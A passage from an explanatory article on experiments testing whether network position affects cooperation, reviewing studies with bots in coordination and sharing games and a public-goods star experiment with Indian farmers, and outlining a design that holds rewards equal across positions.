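Only groups with central bots that made 10% of their choices at random did significantly better than groups without bots. These bots also changed how people played, even on links between people who had no bot as a neighbour. An occasional random choice by a hub can force its neighbours out of a deadlock, but too many create new conflicts.

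The evidence that the central position itself made the difference is weaker. With 10% random choices, central bots solved 17 games and peripheral bots 13, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 27% of the time. Peripheral bots with 30% random choices had the fastest median time, although six of those sessions never finished. Across all levels of randomness, neither central nor peripheral bots were significantly faster than bots in random places.

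The sessions without bots also test how position affects a person's own behaviour. People were randomly placed and equally paid, and their number of neighbours did not significantly predict how often they made a choice that created more conflicts. This is weak evidence about whether position affects cooperation, because nobody had a reason to be selfish.

In a commentary on the study, the economist Simon Gächter suggested varying both centrality and people's incentives for local and global coordination. That would bring the experiment closer to a social dilemma.

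#### A bot that shares nothing

Shirado, Hou and Jung (2023), in *Stingy bots can improve human welfare in experimental sharing networks*, randomly assigned 496 people to places in lines of five, like the one in the bargaining experiments. In each of ten rounds, players had 30 units that were worthless to them but valuable to their neighbours. The people next to the ends earned most, followed by the person in the middle and then the people at the ends. Because the places were assigned at random, position must have caused these differences in earnings.

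In some groups, one player was a bot that gave nothing away. A bot in the middle of the line raised the other players' average satisfaction from 0.59 to 1.10, on a scale from −3 to 3. A bot one place from the end lowered it from 0.35 to −0.16. Once people stop giving to a bot in the middle, the other four players can form two pairs and share everything with their partners. A bot next to the end leaves the person at the end with no partner.

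The same behaviour had opposite effects in different places, though both results only just reached statistical significance in one-sided tests. The game also isn't a social dilemma in the usual sense, because agents lose nothing by giving away worthless units.

### Random places in a public-goods game

Caria and Fafchamps (2017), in *Expectations, Network Centrality, and Public Good Contributions*, came closer to testing whether a hub contributes more. They recruited farmers in the Indian state of Maharashtra and assigned them at random to a star with one centre and seven outer players. Each farmer had three notes worth 50 rupees each. In the more generous version, each note a farmer contributed paid 40 rupees to that farmer and 40 to each neighbour. Contributing a note therefore cost any farmer 10 rupees, but it gave the others a total of 280 rupees if it came from the centre and only 40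 if it came from an outer player.

Before learning their positions, the farmers decided how much they would give in each one. On average, they gave as much at the centre as in the outer positions, although a note from the centre helped seven people. The groups achieved about half of the possible gains from cooperation. They would have achieved 82% if the centre player had always given everything.

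The same people made both decisions, so differences in character can't explain the result, but the format of the questions may have influenced it. Farmers chose a single amount for an outer place, but for the centre they chose an amount for each possible average contribution by the others. This may have encouraged them to match that average, and Caria and Fafchamps acknowledge that the two decisions are not fully comparable.

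Rewards also differed by position. If everyone gave all three notes, the central player would end with 960 rupees and each outer player with 240. A farmer at the centre might give more because each note helps more people, or less because the others can offer only a little in return for a large gift. These motives could cancel out, so equal contributions don't prove that position has no effect.

#### Holding rewards equal

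To isolate the effect of position, an experiment must randomly assign people to positions on a fixed network and offer the same rewards in every position. Random assignment and fixed links prevent people from becoming hubs because they cooperate. Equal rewards prevent a hub from giving more or less because it earns more, pays more or can help more people.

The simplest way to equalise rewards is to have everyone contribute to one fund, split it equally, and use the links only to determine who sees whose contributions. Contributing a coin then costs the same and helps the same number of people, whoever gives it. This would also work for a common pool, such as a lake, if everyone could fish on the same terms. By contrast, the planner in *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) divides a shared resource partly according to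 agents' numbers of links, so position and reward vary together.

Researchers also need a network that separates hubs from brokers, which a star doesn't do because its central agent is both. In the two-triangle network described at the start, they could compare agents that have the same degree but differ in brokerage.

Such an experiment would need many groups, because a star has only one hub. If people's contributions have a standard deviation of 30% of what they hold, and hubs give 10 percentage points more than the rest, researchers would need about 80 groups of eight (640 people) to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Asking everyone to decide both as the hub and as a peripheral member, as Caria and Fafchamps did, would reduce that number. The experiment is even easier with learning programs, since researchers can train the same program in every position repeatedly.
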